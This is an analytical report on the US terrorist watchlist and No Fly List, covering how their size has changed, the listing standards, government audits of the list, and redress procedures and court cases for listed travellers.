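Some published watchlist figures count people and others count records, but news reports often treat the two as the same. A record is a set of identifying details, such as a name and a date of birth. Officials keep two records separate until they confirm that both belong to the same person, so there are more records than people.

CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* (2023) gives about 120,000 people for December 2003, 1.16 million for 2017 and 2 million for the end of 2023, and says the list nearly doubled in six years. A week later, however, CBS News called the 2 million "names" and compared them with the Senate committee's 1.8 million, which are records. An earlier leak also suggests that the larger figures count records rather than people. The New American's *Terrorist Watchlist Including “No-fly List” Leaked Online, Stayed Up for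 Three Weeks* reports that in July 2021 a security researcher, Bob Diachenko, found an unprotected copy of a terrorist watchlist online with 1.9 million records.

*Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025), from a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, gives the most recent count of about 1.1 million people as of August 2024. Fewer than 6,000 of them were US persons, meaning American citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents.

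| Date | Size of the watchlist | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | about 120,000 | people | CBS News |
| April 2004 | about 150,000 | records | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee |
| August 2013 | 680,000 | people | The Intercept |
| 2017 | 1.16 million | people | CBS News |
| July 2021 | 1.9 million | records in a leaked copy | The New American |
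| November 2022 | about 1.8 million | records | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee |
| End of 2023 | about 2 million | "people" or "names", probably records | CBS News |
| August 2024 | about 1.1 million | people | PCLOB |

The number of people on the watchlist rose almost sixfold from 2003 to 2013 and by another 70% by 2017, but it was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2017. The reported doubling after 2017 probably comes from comparing a count of people with a count of records. These sources include no clear count of people for the years between 2017 and 2024, so the number may have peaked during that time.

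US persons have always been a small part of the list. About 5,000 were listed in August 2013, and that number had risen by at most a fifth by August 2024, while the whole list grew by about three-fifths. They were also unevenly spread. Dearborn, Michigan, has only 96,000 residents, about 40% of whom are of Arab descent, but in 2013 it had more listed people than any American city except New York.

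The No Fly List has both grown and shrunk. Before the attacks of September 2001, the aviation authorities' version contained 12 people. By 2006 it had 44,000 names, including that of Bolivia's president, Evo Morales. According to The Intercept, the government then cut it to 4,000 by late 2009 in response to a public backlash. Papers, Please! (2014), a website about the right to travel, reported from the same leaked documents that the list had 47,000 people in August 2013, including 800 US persons.

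Kenneth Hammond's idea that policy swings between the two kinds of error fits the No Fly List better than the wider watchlist, because people notice when an airline refuses to let them board, and some complain. Most people on the wider list never find out that they are on it.

### The Christmas Day bomb and the 2010 rules

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear on a Northwest Airlines flight to Detroit. He was not on the watchlist, although his father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee staff write that the government had enough information to list him and stop him from boarding.

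If the evidence already met the existing standard, agencies had failed to share and use it, and the remedy was to apply that standard properly, which alone would have added names to the list. The government tried to fix how agencies shared information and handled nominations. But it also issued new watchlisting guidance in July 2010, and The Intercept reports that President Obama loosened the criteria for the No Fly List. Nominations and the number of records both rose after the new guidance.

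The No Fly List grew almost twelvefold in less than four years. Part of this growth may have been a correction, since the cut from 44,000 names to 4,000 could have gone too far. Abdulmutallab's case is weak evidence of that because he was not on the watchlist at all, so the stricter No Fly test does not explain why he was able to fly. Fixing the failure in his case would mostly have meant adding people about whom agencies had unused warnings. No published figure shows how many of the 43,000 additional people on the No Fly List fit that description.

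The rules became public in July 2014, when The Intercept published the National Counterterrorism Center's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2013). The guidance, issued more than three years after the Christmas Day attack, still included the President's memorandum on the attack as an appendix.

The 2003 presidential directive that founded the system referred to people "known or appropriately suspected" of involvement in terrorism, without explaining what made a suspicion appropriate. The leaked 2013 guidance is more demanding, because a nominator must have "articulable intelligence or information" which, together with rational inferences, supports the suspicion. Concrete facts and irrefutable evidence are not necessary. The Screening Center's 2016 public description uses nearly the same wording and requires an objective factual basis.

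Official descriptions differ slightly in what officials must suspect. In 2016 the definition of a suspected terrorist covered people who were or had been engaged in terrorism or in preparing or aiding it. GAO's 2025 account also includes people who intend to engage in terrorism, which could extend the list to people who have not yet done anything. The difference may only be GAO's paraphrasing, because GAO describes known and suspected terrorists in one sentence, and the 2016 definition of a known terrorist already included intention.

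The 2013 guidance was most permissive about the quality of information. *Watchlisting Guidance Takeaways*, an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points to a section that rejects only sources that officials know or have determined to be unreliable. Uncorroborated information of doubtful reliability can therefore count, and the ACLU concludes that a single Facebook post or anonymous letter might be enough. The ACLU has sued over the No Fly List and can be expected to choose an unflattering reading, and the nominator still had to draw a reasonable inference from the tip. Even so, the rule leaves much of the decision to the nominator. An analyst who fears missing the next Abdulmutallab can accept tips that a colleague following the same standard would have rejected in 2009.

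### Who can change the rules

The Watchlisting Advisory Council, an informal body of government agencies with no statutory authority, proposes changes to the guidance. The National Security Council, the President's main forum for security policy, approves them. Congress does not vote on the guidance. In *Mislabeled as a Threat*, Senate staff recommended that the Screening Center give the relevant committees the 2023 version and every later one.

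The staff also proposed a separate council at the Department of Homeland Security, with members from outside government, to advise on watchlisting and screening. Its proposed name, the Screening and Watchlisting Advisory Council, is easily confused with that of the existing body. The new council could represent travellers' views, but only in an advisory role.

Officials have a reasonable argument for a low bar. Russ Travers, who helped create the watchlist, told CBS News that being on it does not mean a person is a terrorist, only that some agency thinks the person "needs a closer look". That would justify a low threshold if a closer look were the only consequence, but a listing can also lead a police officer to approach a driver as a possible terrorist, or count against someone who applies for a security clearance.

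### The 2023 rule on identifying details

To add someone to the watchlist, agencies need adequate identifying information as well as suspicion. A record with little more than a common name can match many harmless travellers. In late 2006 the head of TSA's redress office said that about 30,000 airline passengers had been wrongly matched with names on federal watchlists in the preceding year.

In 2023 the government raised this requirement. The FBI told CBS News that it would require more identifying information to list someone and would remove people already on the list whose files had too little. Officials had applied the new rule to the whole list by May 2024, three months before the date of the oversight board's count.

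The new rule probably removed some people from the list, since officials designed it to do so and the timing fits, but the public figures can't establish how many. Taken at face value, they show a fall from 2 million people to 1.1 million in about eight months. Much of that fall may not be real, because the 2 million may have been a count of records, and one person can have several. If each person had 1.8 records on average, there were already about 1.1 million people on the list before the change. If the average was 1.5, the list fell by about 230,000 people.

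The rule also did not raise the standard of suspicion. GAO's 2025 account still gives reasonable suspicion as the standard and treats identifying details as an additional requirement. An agency can still list someone on a weak tip if it has a full set of fingerprints, but it may be unable to list a man whose birth date is unknown, even if it has strong evidence about him. Fewer harmless travellers should now suffer because they resemble someone on the list, but the rule does not help a harmless person whom officials have listed under the right name and birth date.

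### Domestic terrorism and the two memoranda called NSPM-7

The oversight board's count predates President Trump's second term, and there is no public count of the people the FBI has since listed for domestic terrorism. GAO left the number and make-up of listed US persons out of its 2025 report because federal agencies considered that information sensitive. The board's count covers domestic and international cases together, which implies that fewer than 6,000 US persons were on the list for domestic terrorism in August 2024.

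Two presidential memoranda are called National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, or NSPM-7, because the numbering restarted in Trump's second term. The 2017 memorandum concerned sharing information about threats beyond terrorism, such as organised crime and foreign spies. The Screening Center had already begun listing transnational criminals in 2015, and in 2018 the Attorney General authorised it to keep further datasets. The list of transnational criminals had about 40,000 people on it in 2023 and is separate from the terrorist watchlist.

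The 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence directs FBI-led task forces to investigate the people and networks behind such violence. It does not set a new nomination standard, but it could still lengthen the watchlist. The FBI is the only agency that nominates people for purely domestic terrorism, and it can do so when it opens a counterterrorism investigation. More investigations would therefore tend to produce more nominations, even if the FBI required as much evidence as before.

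Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee, has led an inquiry into political abuse of federal watchlists. The Daily Signal's *FBI Improperly Surveilled Catholic School Teacher for Two Years, Senate Report Details* describes the inquiry's findings about Christine Crowder, the wife of a federal air marshal. Her case began under the previous administration and recently became public. Officials put her on a terrorist watchlist after an anonymous tip that she had entered the Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021. The FBI could not confirm the tip with location data or facial recognition, yet the surveillance lasted 23 months. Officials now say she never entered the building.

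Paul's inquiry was meant to find abuses, so this case can't show how common such listings are. The case closely resembles the ACLU's example of an anonymous letter. It also suggests that complaints about the list now come from both parties, since the committee's Democratic staff had earlier raised the concerns of Muslim, Arab and South Asian Americans.

A new independent count may take a while. By April 2026 the oversight board had only one member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). It was still publishing reports, but critics doubted its independence.

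### Why did the list grow?

New threats explain some of the growth. The number of people on the watchlist rose by about 58,000 a year from 2003 to 2013 and by roughly 120,000 a year from 2013 to 2017. During the second period, Islamic State seized much of Iraq and Syria and drew recruits from around the world. But the head of the National Counterterrorism Center put the number of foreign fighters in Syria at just over 12,000 in 2014. Even several times that many would be a small part of the 480,000 people added from 2013 to 2017. Local members of the group and supporters elsewhere would account for more of the increase.

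The list's make-up in 2013 is harder to explain by threats alone. According to documents that The Intercept published, about 280,000 of the 680,000 people on the list had no recognised link to any terrorist group. This was by far the largest category, and cases with little evidence are likely to end up in it. A person with no known group can still be dangerous, since some attackers act alone. Only 8,211 people had suspected ties to al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, which the Obama administration considered the most serious external threat.

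Better information sharing probably mattered most in the early years. Before September 2001, the aviation authorities did not know that the State Department had its own list of terrorists. Combining such lists adds people whom one agency already had reason to suspect, so the total can grow without a lower standard for inclusion.

Later data collection sometimes added details to existing records instead of adding people. In 2013 the National Counterterrorism Center tested Hydra, a secret CIA programme that draws on foreign governments' databases. The centre sent the CIA the names of 555 Pakistanis already in TIDE, and the CIA checked them against passport data and returned more identifying details.

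More direct evidence of slow removal comes from Papers, Please!, which reported that in August 2013 agencies were nominating about 240 people a day and removing about 60. If officials accepted every nomination, that makes about 88,000 additions and 22,000 removals a year. TIDE held a million people, so only about 2% left each year, and at that rate an average entry would stay for more than 40 years. If additions and the removal rate both held steady, TIDE would stop growing only at about 4 million people. If a tenth of the entries left each year instead, it would level off below 900,000.

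Officials acknowledged to CBS News that some names should probably come off the list, but said they lacked the staff to audit every file regularly. Travers was sure that many of the people in the database were dead. Congress's auditors had described removing people who no longer have a link to terrorism as a requirement consistent with the 2003 presidential directive, but the FBI told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee staff that the directive contains no such requirement.

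Agencies also had little incentive to remove people. When TIDE reached a million people in 2013, an internal document celebrated this as "a milestone" and credited the hard work of the unit that maintains the database. Staff who see growth as an achievement are unlikely to spend much time removing names. New information about listed people also may not reach the agencies. In a later report, GAO found that 12 of 26 local law enforcement bodies in four states did not consistently report their encounters with people who might be on the watchlist.

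But slow removal cannot explain the growth of the No Fly List after 2009. Even if officials had removed nobody, they would have had to add 43,000 people in less than four years to a list of 4,000. Better use of existing information may account for some of these additions, and new threats for others. Still, the bar for keeping people off planes almost certainly fell after the attempted bombing. The Intercept reported that officials loosened the criteria, and the timing and scale of the growth make that the most likely main cause.

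For the watchlist as a whole, the evidence that the bar fell is weaker. The written standard of suspicion did not fall, though exceptions allow people who do not meet it to be listed. The list's growth is a poor guide to how officials apply the standard, because slow removal of names would have made the list grow anyway. To find out whether nominators came to accept weaker evidence, someone with a security clearance has to check individual files against the rules, as government auditors have done several times.

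## What did audits of the watchlist find, and what changed afterwards?

Auditors with access to watchlist files have repeatedly found that some people whom the rules required on the list were missing, and that others stayed on after officials should have removed them. The auditors mostly tested whether databases agreed with each other and whether officials followed procedure, and seldom whether the evidence against a listed person amounted to reasonable suspicion.

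### The 2005 audit

The Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, can audit the Screening Center because the FBI runs it. The inspector general's *Review of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2005) examined whether the new center had a workable strategy, cooperated with other agencies and kept a complete, accurate and current list. In January 2005 the center was running two versions of the watchlist, one with 455,002 records and the other with 237,615. They differed in size mainly because staff had built the larger one in a hurry from whatever other agencies supplied.

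To test the list, the auditors picked records from the databases of the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center and looked for them in both versions. Of 59 FBI records, eight were missing from the newer version, which became the only watchlist that April. Two of the eight were missing because the employee who sent the daily update was out of the office and nobody else sent it. Technical problems had delayed the other six, and may have delayed about 20,000 records in all. Of 51 records from the National Counterterrorism Center, three were missing and 12 did not match the original. In one case, a man whose file concerned lost or stolen passports appeared on the watchlist as a woman who belonged to a terrorist group. The auditors also searched for 39 publicly known terrorists and found 37 in both versions.

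The auditors chose these records by judgement, not at random, so eight in 59 is not an estimate for the whole list. They started from agency files and checked whether each name had reached the watchlist, a method that finds missing names but not names that don't belong. To find those, they would have had to start from the watchlist and examine the evidence behind each entry. Sixteen of the auditors' 40 recommendations concerned the accuracy and completeness of the database, but none of those 16 was for the center to check whether the people on the list belonged there.

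The center's director told the auditors that, to err on the side of caution, the center listed people with "any degree of a terrorism nexus", provided it had part of a name and one other identifying detail. About 75% of the roughly 110,000 records that the auditors examined carried the lowest of four handling codes, which tell police how to respond to a listed person. Only 318 carried either of the two highest. A low code can mean that officials know too little about someone, so these figures don't show that most listed people were harmless. The director's account makes it harder to argue that the standard for the whole watchlist started high and later fell, because the 2013 guidance, which required articulable information, was stricter on paper than the practice she described.

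### The 2007 audit and the No Fly List review

Two years later, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007) credited the center with more staff and better checks, but again found both omissions and records that did not belong on the watchlist. At least 20 records of known or suspected terrorists were not reaching all the screening systems that needed them. In September 2006, center staff had also discovered 2,682 records that reached no screening system at all. After reviewing them with the National Counterterrorism Center, the staff concluded that 2,118 should never have been on the watchlist or no longer belonged there.

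The center deleted those 2,118 records in April 2007, seven months after finding them. The delay probably harmed few people, since no border officer or police department was receiving the records. Seven months was still a long time, given that deleting them carried almost no risk.

The auditors also tested 105 records that had already passed the center's routine quality checks and found errors in 38% of them. Identifying details in 35 records disagreed with another agency's database, seven records had not gone to every system they should have, and five had the wrong handling instructions. Some records had more than one fault. A wrong birth date can get a stranger stopped or let a suspect through, but it doesn't show whether the suspicion was sound, so the 38% is not the share of listed people who were innocent.

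One FBI practice made it easier to add people than to remove them. To save time, FBI staff entered international suspects directly into the database that police officers search, before the National Counterterrorism Center had reviewed them. These records did not receive automatic corrections or deletions from the central watchlist, so FBI staff had to make those changes separately.

The most revealing part of the audit concerns the No Fly List. In July 2006 a White House committee issued guidance on how to apply the list's criteria correctly, and the Screening Center then rechecked every record. The list held 71,872 records when the review began. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the center recommended moving 22,412 of them to the Selectee List and decided that another 5,086 belonged on neither list. By 31 January 2007 the No Fly List was down to 34,230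 records. (The subtraction doesn't work exactly, because agencies went on adding and removing names during the review.)

Together, the two groups made up 38% of the original list. This is the audits' best evidence that officials had applied a threshold more loosely than its wording allowed. The new guidance may have tightened the criteria as well as explaining them, which would make the earlier decisions look worse than they were. In most of these cases, the reviewers judged that the evidence justified a search but not a flight ban, so they did not conclude that 38% of the records concerned harmless people. The inspector general's staff checked 15 of the reviewed records and found that the center had carried out its decisions properly, but they did not assess whether the decisions were right.

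The review removed thousands of doubtful entries in about six months, and the No Fly List kept shrinking for a while afterwards. About 17,000 people were on it after the review, if its ratio of records to people was similar to that of the whole watchlist, which had just over two records per person in 2008. Newsday put the number at about 4,000 when the 2009 audit came out. But the review could not prevent officials from loosening the criteria later, as they did after the attempted Christmas Day bombing. By August 2013, the list had grown to 47,000 people.

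A similar check of the entire watchlist went less well. The center expected to finish by the end of 2007, but the inspector general's staff doubted it would. The list was growing by more than 20,000 records a month, and the center could count a record more than once if analysts reviewed it again. Analysts were also finding problems faster than the agencies that supplied the records could resolve them, so the backlog grew from 177 problems in November 2006 to 2,514 in March 2007.

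The center and the FBI accepted all 18 recommendations. When the audit appeared, the inspector general's office marked every one as "resolved", its term for a recommendation that the agency has agreed to act on. The office closes a recommendation only after receiving evidence that the agency has acted, and it had not yet closed any. Among other things, the center had to produce formal procedures for removing outdated records and an agreement on how quickly agencies must deal with complaints.

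### The FBI's nominations in 2008 and 2009

The next two audits examined the FBI's own nominations. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Processes* (2008) was part of a wider review by several agencies' inspectors general. It covered policies more than individual cases, so it produced no error rates. It found that field offices often submitted incomplete or inaccurate nominations and sometimes bypassed FBI headquarters. According to a passage quoted in JURIST's *FBI submitted inaccurate data to terrorist watch list* (2008), the FBI was also "not always removing records" when it should have.

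*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, measured how often this happened. Auditors examined 216 terrorism investigations that the FBI's Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis offices had opened or closed between October 2005 and March 2008.

| What FBI policy required | How often the FBI failed to do it |
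|---|---|
| Nominate the subjects of the investigation | 15% of investigations |
| Process the nomination on time | 78% of first nominations |
| Update the record when new identifying details emerge | 67% of cases that needed an update |
| Remove the subject after closing the case | 8% of closed cases |
| Remove the subject on time | 72% of closed cases |

The FBI was slow both to add people to the watchlist and to remove them. It appeared worse at adding them, but people were counted as missing under an FBI policy that required agents to nominate the subject of every international terrorism investigation, including preliminary ones. The threshold for the watchlist was therefore the threshold for opening a case. Nobody knows how many of the 35 people whom agents failed to nominate were dangerous, though the auditors found that several people with the same names as missing or late-listed subjects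 had tried to cross the US border in the meantime. A passage of the audit quoted by the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit groups, gives an average of 60 days to remove a former subject from the list.

The problem of old names looked much larger outside this sample. The auditors obtained a list of all 68,669 identities that the watchlist attributed to the FBI and found that about 24,000 (35%) belonged to cases with no current terrorism classification. Some of those entries may have been justified, because policy allowed agents to keep certain people listed after a case closed. But when the auditors checked a sample, they found many people who had been properly nominated and should have been removed when the investigation ended, including one who had stayed on for nearly five years.

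Auditors also found that the FBI division that handles fingerprints and criminal records was sending nominations straight to the National Counterterrorism Center, without the headquarters review that policy required. Many came with little or no information about why the person might be linked to terrorism. Officials processed them anyway, even though a nomination without reasons can't meet a standard that requires an objective factual basis. The division also had no formal way to update or remove its nominations, so people could stay on the list indefinitely.

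### Which problems did the FBI fix first?

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's next audit, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's management of terrorist watchlist nominations* (2014), found that the FBI had largely dealt with missing names. Courthouse News Service reported that the share of investigations with subjects whom agents had failed to nominate had fallen from 15% to zero. The inspector general also thought accuracy and timeliness had improved considerably, according to Government Executive's *The FBI Has Built a Better Terrorist Watchlist* (2014).

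The FBI took much longer to fix how it removed people who were not under investigation. In the 2008 audit, staff from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General asked the FBI to require agents to update and remove these entries. The FBI agreed in its response and promised to issue a new policy that March. Fourteen months later, in the 2009 audit, the auditors reported that the FBI still had no process for removing people nominated through its fingerprint division or its overseas offices, and recommended creating one. By 2014, removing someone who was not under investigation took about 78 days. The Washington Times (2014) reported that auditors wanted the FBI to review these entries more than once a year.

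Other requests for faster corrections went back even further. In 2007 the Screening Center told the inspector general's staff that an agreement on time limits for handling complaints needed only signatures. In March 2025 GAO was still recommending that agencies develop overall time limits for handling complaints. It also asked the National Counterterrorism Center to set time limits for removing or correcting the records of US persons, and to monitor whether staff met them.

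On this record, the FBI added missing names faster than it removed names that should have come off the list. The comparison is imperfect because the clearest success involved people under investigation, while the longest delays involved people who were not. The FBI was also slow to add people who were not under investigation. Putting such a person on the No Fly List took an average of 44 business days, or about two months, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI needs two weeks to add person to terrorist watch list*.

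Part of the difference may come from the nature of the task. An agent who opens an investigation has an obvious time to submit a nomination, and headquarters can check that the form arrived. For someone who was never under investigation, no case closes to prompt a removal. An official has to review the listing unprompted and decide that the person no longer needs to be on the watchlist, knowing that a mistake could be traced back to that decision. Fear of blame and the lack of a prompt both make officials more likely to leave the name on the list, and the audits can't separate the two effects.

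The 2014 auditors were still worried about both kinds of error. They recommended more frequent reviews and wanted the FBI to recheck closed investigations in case it had overlooked people convicted of terrorism crimes. They also recommended a single automated system for nominations, because the FBI's case system did not record who had been submitted to the watchlist or what happened next. The FBI accepted all 12 recommendations.

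### The two reports of 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its report on the watchlist on 23 January 2025 and made seven recommendations. Beth Williams, a Republican member, dissented on what the government should tell people about their own listing. The board wanted to publish some unclassified facts about the list but was refused permission. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* describes the recommendations as ways to improve the list's integrity, although its title suggests larger changes.

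GAO finished its own review two months later. Its auditors studied how agencies nominate US persons to the watchlist and handle their complaints, using documents and interviews from eight agencies and data on travellers' complaints. They also interviewed five national associations, including civil rights and police groups. The public version of the report does not give the rate at which people were wrongly listed or wrongly left off.

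GAO made 24 recommendations, four of them secret, to seven agencies. Under several of the public ones, agencies would have to review old decisions. For example, GAO recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of US persons every year, and that the Screening Center monitor whether it completes its own twice-yearly reviews on time. GAO also wanted the Screening Center to pass on new information when someone appeals a decision that relied on the watchlist, such as the refusal of a security clearance, and to reconsider the listing if necessary.

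All seven agencies agreed with the recommendations addressed to them. By August 2025, GAO had closed one and left 23 open. The closed recommendation was for the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office to monitor how quickly it responds to complaints. Five months is a short time to change procedures across several agencies, and the Defense Department and the National Counterterrorism Center both said they were working on the changes. But given what happened after 2007, an agency's agreement is a poor guide to whether it will carry out the recommendations.

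### The oversight board after January 2025

The oversight board soon lost most of its ability to follow up on its report. The week the report came out, an official in the new Trump White House told three of the board's members to resign by the end of 23 January, the day of publication, or be fired, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The White House did not ask Williams to leave. President Trump then fired the board's Democratic members, which led to litigation, according to the website PolicyRisk.

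The board needs three members to approve policy recommendations or open new inquiries, but the previous October it had adopted a policy for working without a quorum. According to ISOC Live's summary of a speech by Williams, staff could continue to investigate, issue reports and make recommendations even with one member left.

In April 2026 Williams, by then the sole member, issued a report supporting Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications from companies in the United States. A critic told Nextgov that the board was meant to be independent and have several members, and that "this is neither". The same objection applies to any future work on the watchlist. A sole member has no colleague who can dissent, and the dismissals of January 2025 are a warning to anyone who might offend the White House. The board can't compel agencies to act, so its influence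 depends on whether people trust its judgement.

### What the auditors could not measure

None of these audits gives a false positive rate for the reasonable suspicion standard. Auditors can establish that an agent submitted a form late or failed to delete a name. To find out how often the standard flags harmless people, they would also need to know what listed people had done or later did. Even if all 216 FBI files in the 2009 audit had been in order, the auditors would not have known how many of the subjects were involved in terrorism.

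The closest measure to a false positive rate in the audits is the rate of mistaken identity. From December 2003 to May 2007, police, border officers and other screeners contacted the Screening Center about more than 99,000 possible matches. In 43.4% of these cases, or about 43,000, the person they had stopped was not the person on the list. In another 53.4% the identity was right, but a correct match only confirms that the person is listed, not that they are dangerous.

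FBI statistics from the 2009 audit roughly indicate how suspicions turn out. The FBI processed about 9,300 nominations from newly opened terrorism investigations between 2005 and the audit, and 8,130 removals in the three years to September 2008. Since agents generally had to remove a subject after closing a case, these numbers suggest that many investigations ended without a lasting reason to keep the person listed. They don't give an error rate, because some removals concerned people listed before 2005, and investigators may close a case for lack of evidence against someone who is dangerous. Names left the list in large numbers when each listing depended on a case that eventually closed, but they left much more slowly in TIDE, where most entries have no such end point.

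Even complete records of what listed people did would leave some doubt about whether the predictions were right. If a listed man never attacks anyone, he may have been harmless all along, or border officers may have kept him out of the country because he was listed. This complicates Bernstein's proposal that agencies compare their predictions with later behaviour. Agencies could begin with people subjected to measures that had little effect on their plans, such as extra airport searches, and count how many later faced terrorism charges or appeared in new intelligence.

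In 2012, GAO examined how agencies had changed the watchlist after the attempted bombing of December 2009. It recommended that the president's homeland security adviser ensure that someone routinely assessed the effects of those changes. By then, agencies had been applying the new rules for almost two years.

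## What have redress and lawsuits achieved for people on the watchlist?

Travellers can prompt a review of their own watchlist files by complaining to the government or suing it. Both have taken people off the list, and one lawsuit changed what the government tells Americans who are barred from flying. No ruling has raised the level of suspicion officials need before listing someone.

### How a complaint moves through DHS TRIP

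Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a complaints procedure for passengers who believe that screeners have wrongly identified them as a threat. TSA runs it as the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which covers problems at airports and borders. Someone who loses a security clearance or a port worker's credential has to appeal instead to the agency that made the decision.

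The traveller describes the problem on a form, such as being searched on every trip or being unable to print a boarding pass. DHS TRIP staff then check whether the problem is connected to the watchlist. In 98% of cases it was not, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Elhady v. Kable* (2019). If the traveller does match a name on the list, the complaint goes to the Screening Center's redress office, which consults the agency that made the nomination and decides whether the person still belongs on the list. DHS TRIP then writes to tell the traveller that the review is over, but doesn't say whether they were ever listed.

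Travellers whom screeners have confused with a listed person can get more practical help. TSA adds them to a "Cleared List", and DHS TRIP may give them a seven-digit number to enter when they book a flight. Border officials can also record that officers should stop pulling these travellers aside.

US persons on the No Fly List whom an airline has refused to board have extra steps available to them, which Judge Fisher (2019) describes in *Kashem v. Barr*. DHS TRIP sends a letter confirming that the person is on the list and explaining how to ask for more information. If the person asks, they receive a second letter with the specific criterion that officials applied. It may also include a summary of the unclassified evidence, and the person is invited to reply. The Screening Center reviews the reply and makes a recommendation to the head of TSA, who can keep the person on the list, remove them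 or ask the center for more information. Someone who stays on the list can challenge the final order in a federal appeals court.

The office that rechecks a listing belongs to the same center that approved it, and nobody independent takes part until a case reaches court. Officials told GAO that other routes, such as freedom of information requests and complaints to inspectors general, generally do not change or reveal a person's status.

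### What happened to 289 complaints

US persons sent DHS TRIP about 20,000 inquiries between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. GAO found that only 289 of them concerned the watchlist. In 21 of these, screeners had mistaken the traveller for someone else. The other 268 came from people who were on the list. Officials removed 88 of those people (33%), moved nine to a less restrictive part of the list and left 171 where they were.

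Officials reject far fewer people when they are first nominated. According to *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV*, a 2021 ruling by the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court, the Screening Center accepts about 99% of the roughly 113,000 nominations it receives each year. Most of those concern foreigners, so the comparison is rough. But the center is also supposed to recheck every listed US person twice a year, so anyone listed for more than six months should already have passed at least one review. Some of the 88 may have been recent additions, and others may have supplied new facts. Reviewers probably also look harder at a file when someone has complained about it.

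The 33% is not the list's error rate, because applicants select themselves. A man who knows he trained with a militant group has less reason to request a review than one who doesn't know why officers keep searching him. This would make removals more common among applicants than on the list as a whole. But a harmless person who seldom travels may never discover a reason to complain. The 268 applicants were only about one in twenty of the US persons on the list, and GAO's figures exclude foreigners, who make up more than 99% of it.

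A removal also doesn't prove that the original listing was a mistake. Officials may remove someone because their information was wrong, or because they had mixed an innocent traveller's details into a suspect's record. But they may also remove someone whose circumstances have changed, such as a person who has broken off contact with a suspected terrorist, and in that case the original listing may have been reasonable.

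When reviewers keep someone on the list, they have decided that the evidence still amounts to reasonable suspicion, not that the person is dangerous. Plenty of harmless people can meet a standard that low. Most of the applicants can't see the evidence, so they can't correct it. Some of the 171 people whose status stayed the same may be false positives, even if officials applied the standard correctly.

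Most people who seek redress because they think they are on the watchlist are wrong. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that nine of the 370 people who did so in 2022 were on it. That is about 2%, in line with the figure in the Virginia court's ruling. It is far below GAO's count of listed applicants, probably because many of those applicants complained about a search or a refused application without mentioning the watchlist. The government's silence also harms the other 361 people, who may go on believing that it suspects them of terrorism.

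### Why the government won't say who is listed

If DHS TRIP told those 361 people that they were not listed, the nine who were not told this would know that they were on the list. The government therefore has to withhold the answer from everyone to keep it from the people who are listed.

Officials have good reasons to keep watchlist status secret. Suspects who learn they are listed may destroy evidence, warn associates or change how they communicate, and the reasons for a listing could expose an informant or a surveillance method. Learning that someone is not listed could be just as useful. The Fourth Circuit gives the example of a terrorist group that finds out which of its members are missing from the list and sends them through the airport.

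Even judges who have ruled against the government have accepted much of this argument. In 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled that the complaints procedure was inadequate, but that officials need not warn people before listing them. It quoted an earlier ruling, *Ibrahim v. DHS*, in which a judge compared the watchlist to investigations of organised crime and wrote that publicity would "ruin" them.

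The argument for secrecy is weakest for the No Fly List, because when an airline refuses to let someone board, that largely reveals that they are on it. Extra searches reveal much less, because most of the people TSA searches more thoroughly are not on the watchlist. But some encounters make it easier for people to infer that they are listed. Anas Elhady, an American citizen whom border officers repeatedly handcuffed and held for hours, testified that they told him "someone like you should have stopped crossing the border by now".

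Secrecy is also a better reason for withholding evidence from the traveller than from an independent reviewer. Judges can read classified files in private, and lawyers with security clearances can sometimes see them too, without the government having to tell a suspect anything. The Virginia court objected to the lack of notice and the lack of a neutral decision-maker, and the danger of alerting terrorists is hardly a reason to do without a neutral decision-maker.

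### Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, as she was on her way to a flight. An FBI agent had misread a nomination form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put her on the No Fly List. She sued, and the case went to trial. In *Ibrahim v. DHS* (2014), Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct its records and tell her that she was no longer on the list.

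Ibrahim needed nine years to get an official answer about an error on a form. Her victory corrected the consequences of that error but did not give other travellers a right to learn their status. Her case also couldn't settle how much suspicion justifies a listing, because the agent had never meant to put her on the No Fly List.

### Latif and the new No Fly letters

*Latif v. Holder* changed the redress procedure. Ten people sued in Oregon in 2010 after airlines refused to let them board. At the time, DHS TRIP sent even people on the No Fly List a letter that neither confirmed nor denied their status. They couldn't learn the reasons and had no assurance that an airline would let them fly in future.

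The case nearly ended in 2011, when the trial court decided that only an appeals court could hear it. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, sent it back in 2012. In 2014 the trial court ruled that the complaints procedure violated the constitutional right to due process and the law on how federal agencies make decisions. The court said the government had to give the plaintiffs notice and a chance to answer the evidence. It suggested providing unclassified summaries or disclosing the classified reasons to lawyers with security clearances.

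The government responded to the lawsuit by introducing the letters it now sends to US persons on the No Fly List. It also told several of the plaintiffs that they were not on the list, which ended their claims. The lawsuit did not require the government to tell people on the wider watchlist anything more.

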